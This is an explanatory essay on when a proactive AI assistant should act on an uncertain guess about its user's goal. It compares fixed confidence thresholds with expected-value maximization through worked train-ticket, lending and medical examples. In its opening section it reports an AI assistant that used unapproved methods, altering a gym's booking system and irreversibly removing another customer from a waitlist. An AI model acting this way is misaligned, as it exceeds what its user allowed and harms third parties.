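# When acting above a confidence threshold agrees with maximizing expected value: how an assistant should decide to intervene when its user's goal is uncertain

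## What are the two rules, and when do they count as matching?

A proactive assistant is software that can act for a person without waiting for an order. It reads an inbox, a calendar or a stream of sensor data, estimates what the person wants, and decides whether to step in. Because the estimate may be wrong, the assistant needs a rule for when to act on it. Designers mostly use one of two rules. Under a threshold rule, the assistant acts when its probability that the person wants something exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.9. Under an expected-value rule, it weights the benefit of acting if the person wants the help, and the harm if she does not, by their probabilities, and acts when the weighted benefit is larger. The two rules are equivalent for some payoffs, but for others they lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

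The problem is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each message as the user opened it, computed the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. Assistants now have wider powers and can do more damage. In August, ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that used methods its user had not approved to get a result the user had asked for. The assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo.

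### The hidden goal

An assistant acts for a principal, or user, who knows what she wants when the assistant does not. Researchers often model this as an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one payoff but only the human knows what it depends on. The hidden goal can be almost anything. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task whose goal is a set of tests the finished program should pass, and the environment used in that work has roughly 10^400 possible goals. A goal hypothesis is one candidate account of what the principal wants.

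An example with two hypotheses shows how the rules work. Suppose the principal has a meeting in another city on Thursday. Her assistant has her payment card and standing permission to use it, but she has not asked for a train ticket. Booking one would be an intervention, meaning an action she has not explicitly ordered. Call G the hypothesis that she wants the ticket. The case would be different without her permission to use the card. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, keeps permission out of the probabilities. It requires the assistant to verify permission rather than rely on a confident guess that the principal would agree.

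At the start the assistant gives G a probability of 0.3, because she usually drives. Then she opens a railway timetable. Say she does this on 60% of the occasions when she wants a ticket and on 10% of those when she does not. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

- wants the ticket: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
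- does not want it: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- probability of G after the evidence: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72

The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Here, P(G | E) = 0.72, where E is the evidence. If she had left the timetable closed, the same arithmetic would have given 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16.

Her goal may not be the only hidden fact that matters. Tang and colleagues also list how urgent the need is, how far the task has progressed, whether she can tolerate an interruption now, and what she would endorse in the long run. A state specifies every hidden fact that affects the payoff. Strictly, the posterior assigns a probability to each state, and P(G | E) is the total probability of the states in which G is true. The ticket case has only two states, wanted and unwanted, so a single number describes the whole posterior.

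### What acting is worth

Suppose a wanted booking is worth +10 to the principal, an unwanted one −40, and doing nothing 0. The numbers are stipulated and the units arbitrary, but the imbalance is realistic. With an unwanted ticket, the principal loses either the fare or the time it takes to get it back, and it may be unclear who owes what. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) quotes an industry figure who calls liability "wide open", with no standards for when an agent buys something the user did not intend.

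The decision depends on the advantage of acting, d(s), which is the payoff of intervening in state s minus the payoff of doing nothing in that state. In the ticket example, d is +10 if she wants the booking and −40 if she does not. These values equal the payoffs of booking because doing nothing has a payoff of 0 in both states. If she would lose a client by missing the train, doing nothing would have a negative payoff in the state where she wants the ticket, and d there would be larger than 10.

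The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an advantage of +5 in rain and −5 in sunshine, which averages to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes still rank in the same order, but the advantage becomes +2 in rain and −4 in sunshine. The average is then −0.4, so the walker should leave the umbrella at home. Similarly, an assistant that knows only that its principal prefers a wanted ticket to no ticket, and no ticket to an unwanted one, does not know enough to decide by expected value.

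### The two rules

The threshold rule names one goal G and one number t. The assistant intervenes if and only if P(G | E) > t.

The expected-value rule takes each available action, multiplies its payoff in every state by the posterior probability of that state, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. When the only options are one intervention and doing nothing, this comes to averaging the advantage of acting. The assistant intervenes if and only if

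Σ P(s | E) · d(s) > 0,

where the sum runs over all the states. For the ticket at a posterior of 0.72 the sum is 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × (−40) = 7.2 − 11.2 = −4, so the assistant leaves the ticket alone. With a threshold of 0.5 it would have bought it. The principal probably does want this ticket, and buying it is still a bad bet on her behalf.

Some working systems use a confidence threshold, and others maximize expected value. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model watches desktop activity and calls a language model whenever its probability that help is warranted reaches 0.5. The paper uses the same cutoff for all 14 language models it tests. Work on assistance games tends to use expected value instead. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024)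 infers a distribution over its user's goals and plans, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. *Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) compares the two rules for loading web pages before the user clicks on them. It dismisses "execute if the probability exceeds 0.5" as a heuristic. Its alternative is to multiply the gain from a correct guess by the probability of that guess, subtract the cost, and act if the result is positive.

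### Fixed and recomputed thresholds

Much of the confusion about thresholds comes from using the word for two different things. A fixed threshold is a single number, set before the evidence arrives and applied to every posterior. A recomputed threshold is a formula that gives a new number for each situation.

Horvitz derives his threshold from the payoffs and recomputes it when they change. The threshold rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted pop-up then does more harm. It falls when the screen is bigger, because the pop-up is less of a nuisance, and when the user is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also recompute their threshold. Their system estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely she is to accept it, and it requires a lower probability of acceptance when need is more likely.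 If a false alarm and a missed chance to help are equally harmful, the required probability of acceptance is 0.5 when the need is certain and 0.8 when the probability of need is 0.25. Fu and colleagues compare this rule with a plain cutoff of 0.5 and with a cutoff computed once from the harms of the two errors. That second cutoff counts as fixed because it doesn't change while the system is running.

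The ticket shows what recomputing can do. Suppose some fares are refundable, and an unwanted refundable ticket costs the principal only 5. At the same posterior of 0.72, booking is now worth 7.2 − 1.4 = +5.8. An assistant that can read the fare conditions can lower its threshold for those tickets and book. An assistant with one threshold for every fare cannot. (If it could not see the fare conditions, they would belong to the hidden state, and there would be nothing to recompute from.)

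Whether the threshold rule agrees with maximizing expected value is a meaningful question only if the threshold t is fixed. If t can be recomputed for each decision, it can be set just below the posterior whenever acting is better and just above it whenever acting is worse. The two rules then never disagree, because choosing t already requires comparing the expected values.

### What counts as a match

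Two rules match if they give the same decision at every posterior that can arise, except at ties. A tie is a posterior at which acting and doing nothing have equal expected value, so either decision is equally good. In the simplest case, this happens when the probability that the action is wanted equals the break-even probability c/(b + c), where b is the benefit of a wanted action and c is the harm from an unwanted one.

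The posteriors that can arise depend on the assistant's prior and what it can observe. If it sees only the timetable, the only possible posteriors are 0.16 and 0.72, and booking has a negative expected value at both. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 then match the expected-value rule, since neither ever leads to a booking. A threshold of 0.5 does not match, because it leads to a booking at 0.72.

Suppose the assistant also sees whether she writes to a colleague to say that she is coming. She does this 70% of the time when she wants a ticket and 20% of the time when she does not, whether or not she has opened the timetable. If she opens the timetable and then writes to the colleague, the posterior probability that she wants a ticket rises from 0.72 to 0.90.

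| What the assistant has seen | Posterior | Expected value of booking | Expected-value rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable left closed | 0.16 | −32 | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| Timetable opened | 0.72 | −4 | wait | book | wait | wait |
| Timetable opened, message sent | 0.90 | +5 | book | book | book | wait |

The other combinations leave the posterior below one half, where the entry in all four columns would be "wait". The threshold of 0.75 still matches, but the threshold of 0.95 no longer does, even though both the threshold and the payoffs are the same as before.

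Agreement in most cases would be a poor substitute for this definition. Suppose the assistant decides only after it has had the chance to see both pieces of evidence. The combination that brings the posterior to 0.90 occurs 14% of the time, so an assistant with a threshold of 0.95 agrees with the expected-value rule the other 86% of the time. But it never books a ticket, and the 14% of cases where it disagrees are the only ones in which it could have done any good.

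Limits on the posterior also arise outside toy examples. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks and must infer which one the person wants. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only good move for shape A and one of two equally good moves for shape B. A robot that models the person as a flawless builder working alone gives the sideways move a probability of 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If it began with probability q for A, it ends with 2q/(1 + q). A start of 0.25 gives 0.4, and any start below one third gives less than one half, the point where this robot's expected-value decision switches. From such a start, when the person wants A and makes the clearest move available, the robot still completes B. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 both match the expected-value rule here, and under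 all three the robot builds the wrong shape. Their remedy is to change the inference so that the robot reads the person's moves as deliberate signals.

Two rules that use the same posterior can match even if that posterior is inaccurate. If the assistant is poorly calibrated, so that the goals it rates at 0.9 turn out to be real only 60% of the time, the two rules can match perfectly and both lead to the wrong action.

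### Why the question matters

A threshold is easy to state, audit and tune. An auditor can check a log to confirm that every unrequested purchase was made at a probability above 0.9, without judging how bad an unwanted purchase would be. Fu and colleagues cite tunable and auditable control as a reason for keeping the gate separate from the model that writes the suggestions. LookOut users could enter either payoffs for the outcomes or just two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting.

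A confidence threshold is usually meant to maximize expected value. Horvitz holds that an agent should act on its own only when acting has the higher expected value for the user, and that a threshold someone sets directly implies an underlying model of payoffs, even if no one has written it down. Language models seem to have such thresholds already. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models a prediction task and let them either go ahead on their own answer or hand the case to a human. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. If some fixed threshold matches expected value in a given job, an operator can work out which of these two is closer to it. If none does, adjusting the threshold will not remove every error.

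The two rules can stop matching if the advantage of acting depends on something hidden besides the goal, if the assistant has more to choose from than a single action for a single goal, or if it can gather more evidence before deciding. An example from An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, involves the last two conditions. In each of two situations, a home assistant predicts with probability 0.72 that its user would like the lights adjusted. In one it has watched her do this many times, and in the other it is extrapolating from other people's habits. An and colleagues recommend that it adjust the lights in the first situation and only suggest doing so in the second. Treating the situations differently would be a mistake if the assistant could only act or stay silent, the payoffs were the same in both, and it had nothing to gain later from what it learned, because a probability of 0.72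 would then give the same expected value whatever its source. The recommendation makes sense because the assistant can also suggest, ask or wait, and asking the user is more useful when the assistant knows little about her.

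## How is the threshold computed for one goal and two actions?

With one goal and two actions, there are four possible outcomes, because the assistant either acts or does nothing and the principal either has the goal or does not. Horvitz writes their payoffs as u(A,G), u(A,¬G), u(¬A,G) and u(¬A,¬G), where A stands for acting, G for the goal and ¬ for "not". The break-even probability depends only on these four numbers.

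### From four payoffs to one number

Write p for P(G | E). The expected value of each action is the average of its two payoffs:

- acting: p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)
- doing nothing: p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

The assistant should act when acting has the larger average. Collecting the payoffs with the goal present on the left, and those with the goal absent on the right, turns this condition into

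p · [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] > (1 − p) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)].

The bracket on the left is b, the benefit of acting when the goal is present. The bracket on the right is c, the harm of acting when it is absent. If both are positive, the rest is rearrangement:

- p · b > (1 − p) · c
- p · (b + c) > c
- p > c/(b + c) = p*

For the train ticket, b is 10 − 0 = 10 and c is 0 − (−40) = 40, so p* = 40/50 = 0.80. The posterior of 0.72 is below this threshold and the posterior of 0.90 is above it. The fixed threshold of 0.75 gave the right decisions only because no combination of evidence led to a posterior between 0.75 and 0.80.

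Dividing p · b > (1 − p) · c by (1 − p) · b instead gives the odds form:

p/(1 − p) > c/b.

The assistant needs odds of better than 4 to 1 that she wants the ticket. Odds are convenient because Bayes' rule updates them by multiplication. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7. Opening the timetable is six times as likely if she wants a ticket, which brings the odds to 18 to 7, or about 2.6 to 1. Writing to her colleague is 3.5 times as likely if she wants one, which brings them to 9 to 1. To pass 4 to 1, the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by more than 9.3, and the timetable alone multiplies them by only 6.

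Doubling the starting odds therefore has the same effect on the decision as halving c/b. For this reason, Ling and Sheng call prior probabilities and costs interchangeable in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008).

### The medical origin

Pauker and Kassirer published this formula in 1975 for physicians who must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it. The net benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it, and the net harm H is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't have the disease. The physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which is c/(b + c) with b = B and c = H.

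Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting. The formula assumes that the four payoffs don't depend on p. That assumption fails for recurrent blood clots, because doctors diagnose a recurrence only when a new clot appears, and a new clot is also what the treatment should prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest treating the underlying condition as certain and comparing the risk of a clot with the harm of the drug. In the ticket example, the equivalent mistake would be to reduce b because she may not want to travel, which p already accounts for.

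### Horvitz's graph and the LookOut assistant

Horvitz presents the calculation as a graph with p, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and expected value on the vertical axis. The left edge shows the payoffs when the goal is absent, and the right edge shows those when it is present. One straight line joins the two payoffs of acting, and another joins the two payoffs of doing nothing. At any probability, the better action is the one whose line is higher. For the ticket, the line for booking rises from −40 to +10 and the line for doing nothing stays at 0, so they cross at 0.80. If booking an unwanted ticket had a payoff of −5 instead of −40, the lines would cross at one third.

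In LookOut, Horvitz's email add-on, p came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When p was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the most relevant week or month instead. When p was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user first. Asking is a third action, so it adds a third line to the graph. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and withdrew.

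LookOut worked out the thresholds from the payoffs and then compared each new probability with them, so it did not have to recalculate expected values for every message. It handled timing separately. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it on those messages.

The even split in the training set could have distorted the probabilities. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives how a probability should change when the goal is rarer in use than in training. If a classifier's 0.80 is correct for a half-and-half mixture, but only one message in ten calls for scheduling, the correct probability is 0.31. Comparing the uncorrected 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 would then lead to action on messages that should have been left alone. LookOut kept learning from its user's own mail, which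 would tend to shrink this error.

### The same threshold from a cost matrix

Machine-learning researchers usually derive the formula in terms of costs and predictions. Elkan writes c(i, j) for the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j, and a benefit counts as a negative cost. Here class 1 means that she wants the ticket, and predicting class 1 means booking it.

| | Ticket not wanted | Ticket wanted |
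|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | c(0,0) = 0 | c(0,1) = 0 |
| Book | c(1,0) = 40 | c(1,1) = −10 |

The threshold is

p* = [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)],

which again comes to 40/50. The lecture slides in LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning* give a lending example with a much lower threshold. Lending to someone who defaults costs 1,000, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs 10. The bank should therefore refuse whenever the chance of default exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. It would turn away an applicant who was 98% likely to repay.

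Multiplying all four entries of the matrix by the same positive number changes only the unit, and adding the same constant to all four changes only the baseline, so neither affects any decision. Elkan gives both results. Ling and Sheng prove the stronger result that a constant can be added to a single column, meaning to the costs of both actions in one state. The principal bears that extra cost whatever the assistant does, so it cancels out of the comparison. For example, adding 10 to the "wanted" column of the ticket matrix makes a missed ticket cost 10 and a correct booking cost 0. The threshold is then 40/(40 + 10), which is still 0.80.

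Adding a constant to a row does move the threshold, because it changes the value of only one action. A booking fee of 2 lowers b to 8 and raises c to 42, which moves the threshold to 0.84. Multiplying a single column also moves it. For example, doubling the "not wanted" column gives 80/90, or 0.89.

After all the permitted changes, only the ratio c/b remains. An operator therefore only needs to know how many wanted bookings would make up for one unwanted booking, and doesn't have to assign a value to each of the four outcomes.

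The column rule also shows that a cost matrix Elkan criticizes still leads to the right lending decisions. The matrix comes with a well-known German credit dataset and assigns costs of 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one, and 0 for each correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost. The matrix does misstate profits. If each of the four outcomes happens once, the bank ends up 8 worse off than if it makes four loans that are all repaid, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. Subtracting 1 from the "good customer" column gives a matrix Elkan would accept, with refusals at 0, bad loans at 5 and good loans at −1. Under either matrix, the bank should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6.

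### When doing nothing has a cost

If missing the meeting would lose her a client, doing nothing when she wants the booking should have a negative payoff, say −30, rather than 0. A wanted booking is still worth +10, so b is now 10 − (−30) = 40 and the threshold drops to 40/80 = 0.50. At the posterior of 0.72, booking still has an expected value of −4, but doing nothing now has an expected value of 0.72 × (−30) = −21.6, so the assistant should book. On the graph, the line for doing nothing now slopes down to −30 and meets the booking line at 0.50.

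The opposite mistake is to count one loss twice. A designer might enter +10 for a wanted ticket and −10 for a missed one, reasoning that missing it forfeits a benefit of 10. That doubles b to 20 and lowers the threshold to 0.67, so the assistant wrongly books the ticket at a confidence of 0.72. Elkan warns against this kind of opportunity cost, which is measured from a different baseline than the other entries.

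The choice of baseline also matters in recent systems. Fu and colleagues built a gate with the threshold c/(b + c), where c is the cost of a false alarm and b is the cost of a missed chance to help multiplied by the probability that help is needed. Their benefit score gives a system 1 point for each correct offer and also charges it for each missed one, so maximizing the score requires a b that is larger by 1 when help is certainly needed. In that case, with both error costs set to 1, the gate requires a probability of 0.5, but a threshold of one third would earn the highest score.

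### Cases without an ordinary threshold

The derivation assumed that b and c are both positive. Elkan calls the equivalent conditions on the matrix "reasonableness" conditions: a wrong label should cost more than the right one, whichever class is the true one. In symbols, c(1,0) > c(0,0) and c(0,1) > c(1,1). Elkan works out what happens if one of them fails and leaves the case where both fail to the reader. The inequality p · b > (1 − p) · c covers all of them:

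| b | c | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | act when p > c/(b + c) |
| positive | negative | always act |
| negative | positive | never act |
| negative | negative | act when p < c/(b + c) |

If the railway refunded unused tickets in full and added a voucher worth 2, even an unwanted booking would leave her better off. Then c = −2, and the assistant should book at any probability. The formula gives −2/8 = −0.25, which every probability exceeds, so the decision happens to be right. But if b were 1 instead of 10, the formula would give −2/(−1) = 2. No probability exceeds 2, so a program that applied the formula without checking the signs would never book. With b = −50 and c = 40, the formula gives −4, and the program would always book, even though booking is wrong at every probability. Tang and colleagues count a crossing as a valid switch point only if it lies between 0 and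 1. Even with this rule, the program has to check which line is higher.

If c is exactly zero, the threshold is 0 and any chance of a benefit justifies acting. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* excludes this case from its version of the formula because every real treatment does some harm. The case does occur in tests of language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that nine of the ten popular tests it examines mark answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer then scores no lower than an abstention, so a model that maximizes its score should guess at every question.

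When b and c are both negative, the formula still gives a threshold between 0 and 1, but the assistant should act below it instead of above it. This can happen just because someone has defined G as the opposite of the goal the action serves. Let G be the hypothesis that the user wants to drive, and assume that she otherwise wants to take the train. Booking a train ticket is worth −40 if G is true and +10 if it is false, so b = −40, c = −10, and c/(b + c) = 0.20. The assistant should book when the probability that she wants to drive is below 0.20, which is the same as booking when the probability that she wants a ticket is above 0.80. An assistant that booked only when the probability of driving was above 0.20 would choose the worse action at every probability except exactly 0.20, where booking and not booking have equal expected value.

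### What a chosen threshold implies

The formula also runs in the other direction. Solving t = c/(b + c) for the ratio gives

c/b = t/(1 − t).

A designer who picks 0.95 to maximize expected value is assuming that an unwanted action is 19 times as bad as a wanted one is good, compared with doing nothing. To justify that threshold, an unwanted ticket would need to have a value of −190 to the principal, not −40.

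| Threshold t | Implied ratio c/b | Harm of an unwanted action if a wanted one is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 (1/19) | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 990 |

The ratio climbs steeply as the threshold approaches 1. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the implied harm of an unwanted action, relative to the benefit of a wanted one, by more than five.

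Medical researchers use this conversion to check whether a threshold is sensible. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, take a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy when the risk of high-grade cancer is above 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to wait for a risk above 20%, which would mean treating a missed cancer as only four times as bad.

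*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the conversion to exam marking. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

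We can interpret thresholds that nobody chose in the same way. If the handover points that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated are the models' break-even points, GPT-5-mini, at 53%, acts as though, compared with handing the case over, a wrong decision were about 1.1 times as bad as a right one is good. For GPT-5-nano, at 91%, the ratio is about 10, so at most one of the two ratios can be right for a given job.

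## Which payoffs make a fixed threshold exactly right?

A threshold implies a single ratio of harm to benefit, but a job may not have one. The train ticket did because it had only two states, wanted and unwanted. In practice, a principal may want a ticket so she can travel to sign a contract or to sit through a routine briefing. She may have no use for it because she has decided to drive or because the meeting has moved online. The threshold rule depends only on P(G), the total probability of all the wanted states.

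### The condition

Take two actions and any finite number of states, and let G also stand for the set of states in which the goal is present. Assume that at least one state lies in G and at least one outside it, that the action makes a difference in at least one state, and that t lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then "intervene if P(G) exceeds t" matches the expected-value rule at every possible posterior if and only if, for some positive numbers b and c,

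- d(s) = b for every state s in G,
- d(s) = −c for every state s outside G,
- t = c/(b + c).

In other words, every wanted action has to be equally helpful and every unwanted action equally harmful, compared with doing nothing. The payoffs themselves can vary as much as they like, because only the difference between acting and not acting matters:

| State | Book | Do nothing | d |
|---|---|---|---|
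| Wants the ticket, contract to sign | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| Wants the ticket, routine briefing | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Will drive | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Meeting cancelled, client lost | −140 | −100 | −40 |

The contract is worth 100 to her in either column, since without a booking she would buy a ticket at the station and still get there. The lost client also costs her 100 in either column. Ling and Sheng's column rule applies again, with a different constant for each state, so the threshold of 0.80 is still exactly right.

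### The proof

Pick any state g inside G and any state h outside it. Consider a posterior that puts probability q on g and 1 − q on h, so that P(G) = q. The expected advantage of acting is

f(q) = q · d(g) + (1 − q) · d(h),

which is a straight line in q. If the two rules match, f cannot be positive at any q below t or negative at any q above t. A straight line has no jumps, so it must be zero at t itself:

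t · d(g) + (1 − t) · d(h) = 0.

This equation holds for every choice of g and h. If we keep h fixed and replace g with another state in G, the rest of the equation stays the same, so d must have the same value, b, at every state in G. The same argument with g fixed shows that d has one value, −c, at every state outside G. The equation then becomes t · b = (1 − t) · c, so t = c/(b + c).

Both b and c must also be positive. The threshold rule doesn't act at q = 0, so f(0) = −c cannot be positive, which means c ≥ 0. The equation gives b the same sign as c. If one were zero, both would be, and the action would make no difference in any state, which the assumptions exclude.

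Conversely, if d has these values, the expected advantage is P(G) · b − (1 − P(G)) · c = (b + c) · (P(G) − t), which is positive exactly when P(G) exceeds t.

The proof uses two-state posteriors only to keep the algebra short. The result doesn't depend on them, which matters because an assistant will hardly ever narrow things down to exactly two states. With three states, every posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The threshold rule and the expected-value rule each switch along a straight line across the triangle, and two straight lines that share even a short stretch are the same line. So if the rules agree in a small patch of posteriors around one point of the boundary, the whole condition must hold. The same argument works for more states, with planes in place of lines. It requires posteriors that can vary in every direction within the patch, which some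 kinds of evidence don't allow.

The proof uses only one property of expected value, which is that it varies linearly with the belief. Perea (2025), in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, builds axioms on the same property. Perea considers a person who has a preference between choices at every possible belief, and assumes that the strength of the preference varies linearly with the belief. If no choice weakly dominates another, the preferences that satisfy the axioms are exactly those that expected utility can represent.

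### What the condition asks of a designer

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, also start from preferences at every probability distribution, and give conditions under which those preferences fix an "almost-unique" table of payoffs. For a fixed threshold, that table is very restrictive. A threshold of 0.95 implies a harm-to-benefit ratio of 19, and a designer who wants it to be right at every posterior is also assuming that all unwanted actions are equally bad. That second assumption adds nothing when there are only two states, but with twenty it is a strong claim about the job, and I doubt that many people who set thresholds know they are making it.

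Thresholds of exactly 0 and 1 are exempt from the condition because the decision doesn't switch at any confidence between them. A threshold of 1 means never acting, which is right whenever the action helps in no state, however much the harms differ. A threshold of 0 is right if unwanted actions do no harm at all, even if the benefits differ.

When the values do vary, comparing pairs of states still shows what a threshold can guarantee. Suppose a wanted ticket is always worth 10, but an unwanted one costs 5 if the fare is refundable and 40 if it is not, and the assistant can't see which. If the assistant knew the fare was refundable, it should book when the probability that the ticket is wanted is above 1/3. If it knew the fare was not refundable, the threshold would be 0.8. No single threshold t is right in both cases, but booking is always right above 0.8 and always wrong below 1/3. Between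 those values, the right choice depends on how likely an unwanted ticket is to be refundable. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025) uses pairs in much the same way to find which changes in payoffs make people more cautious whatever they believe. With two actions, it is enough to check every pair made up of one state that favours the first action and one that favours the second.

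A threshold that covers many separate decisions has to meet a further requirement: the ratio c/b must be the same in all of them, though the scale can differ. Elkan gives an example from card payments in which the ratio changes. If a bank approves a payment of x dollars, it earns 2% of x when the payment is legitimate and loses x when it is fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. The advantage of approving is then 0.02x + 20 for a legitimate payment and −(x + 20) for a fraudulent one, so the bank should approve when the probability that the payment is legitimate exceeds

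(x + 20)/(1.02x + 40).

That comes to 0.66 for a $20 payment, 0.85 for $100 and 0.96 for $1,000, and it never goes above 0.981. A fixed threshold of 0.97 would be nearly right for all large payments but far too strict for small ones. The bank can see x, so it can recompute the threshold for each payment.

### Evidence that leaves the average stakes alone

A fixed threshold can still match expected-value maximization at every posterior that arises, even if the stakes vary and the assistant can't see them, provided the evidence doesn't change the average harm of an unwanted action or the average benefit of a wanted one. In the hidden-fares example, suppose that 60% of unwanted tickets would be refundable, and that when the user doesn't want a ticket she opens the timetable 10% of the time, whatever the fare. Opening it then lowers the total probability of the unwanted states but leaves the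 60:40 split between them unchanged, so the average harm of an unwanted ticket stays at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19.

In general, if evidence E moves probability between G and its complement but never within either, the expected advantage is

P(G | E) · b̄ − (1 − P(G | E)) · c̄.

Here b̄ is the average of d over the states in G, weighted by their probabilities given G, and c̄ is the average harm over the states outside G, weighted in the same way. Both are fixed before any evidence arrives. If both are positive, the threshold c̄/(b̄ + c̄) is exactly right. For the ticket, the threshold is 19/29, or about 0.66. At the posterior of 0.72, booking has an expected value of 7.2 − 0.28 × 19 ≈ 1.9, so the assistant should book.

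The assumption here restricts the evidence rather than the payoffs. Each piece of evidence must be equally probable in every state in G, and equally probable in every state outside G, though the two probabilities can differ. A slightly weaker assumption is also enough, under which evidence may shift probability between states with the same d, and may even change the average d inside and outside G, as long as it multiplies both averages by the same factor.

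New evidence can easily make the fixed threshold wrong. Suppose the assistant notices a page of cheap advance fares on her screen, and among the unwanted states such a page is three times as likely when the fare is non-refundable as when it is refundable. The split between refundable and non-refundable fares in those states moves from 60:40 to 1:2, the average harm rises to 28.3, and the correct threshold rises to 0.74. If the probability that she wants the ticket is still 0.72, booking now has an expected value of −0.7, but an assistant with the fixed threshold of 0.66 would book.

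Tang and colleagues similarly warn that, for proactive assistants, a fixed threshold on the probability of need may not be optimal unless the value of intervening rises with that probability and the action's other attributes are fixed or "correctly marginalized" (averaged out). Averaging gives the right decision at each posterior, but the threshold stays fixed only if the average is the same whatever the evidence. An assistant that recomputes the average after seeing the fares page is also recomputing its threshold.

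It is unclear how often real evidence meets this requirement, but it seems unlikely to be common. If an email contains the word "urgent", the user is probably more likely to want a meeting, and the meeting probably matters more. A classifier that responds to the word would then change both P(G) and b̄.

### Ordered states and a cutoff on the evidence

The other exception drops the requirement of constant stakes and allows evidence to move probability within G. In exchange, both the states and the evidence must have an order. Suppose the ticket has three states, ranked by how much the principal needs it:

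- she has no use for it: d = −40
- she would like it but could easily drive: d = +2
- she has to go by train: d = +20

G consists of the last two states. The assistant observes her for three days and counts the days on which she opens the timetable. Her chance of opening it on any given day is 10%, 40% or 70%, depending on the state, and the days are independent given the state. A high count makes the third state more likely relative to the second, so the average benefit of a wanted ticket changes with the evidence.

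The payoffs have what economists call the single crossing property. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) defines this to mean that if the higher action is better in one state, it is also better in every higher state. With two actions, d can go from negative to positive as the state rises, but never back. Only the signs of d matter, so values of −40, +20 and +2 would also qualify.

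The evidence has a monotone likelihood ratio. This requires that, for any two states, the probability of a count in the higher state divided by its probability in the lower one never falls as the count rises. For the highest and lowest ticket states, the ratio is 0.04 for a count of zero, 0.8 for one, 16 for two and 343 for three.

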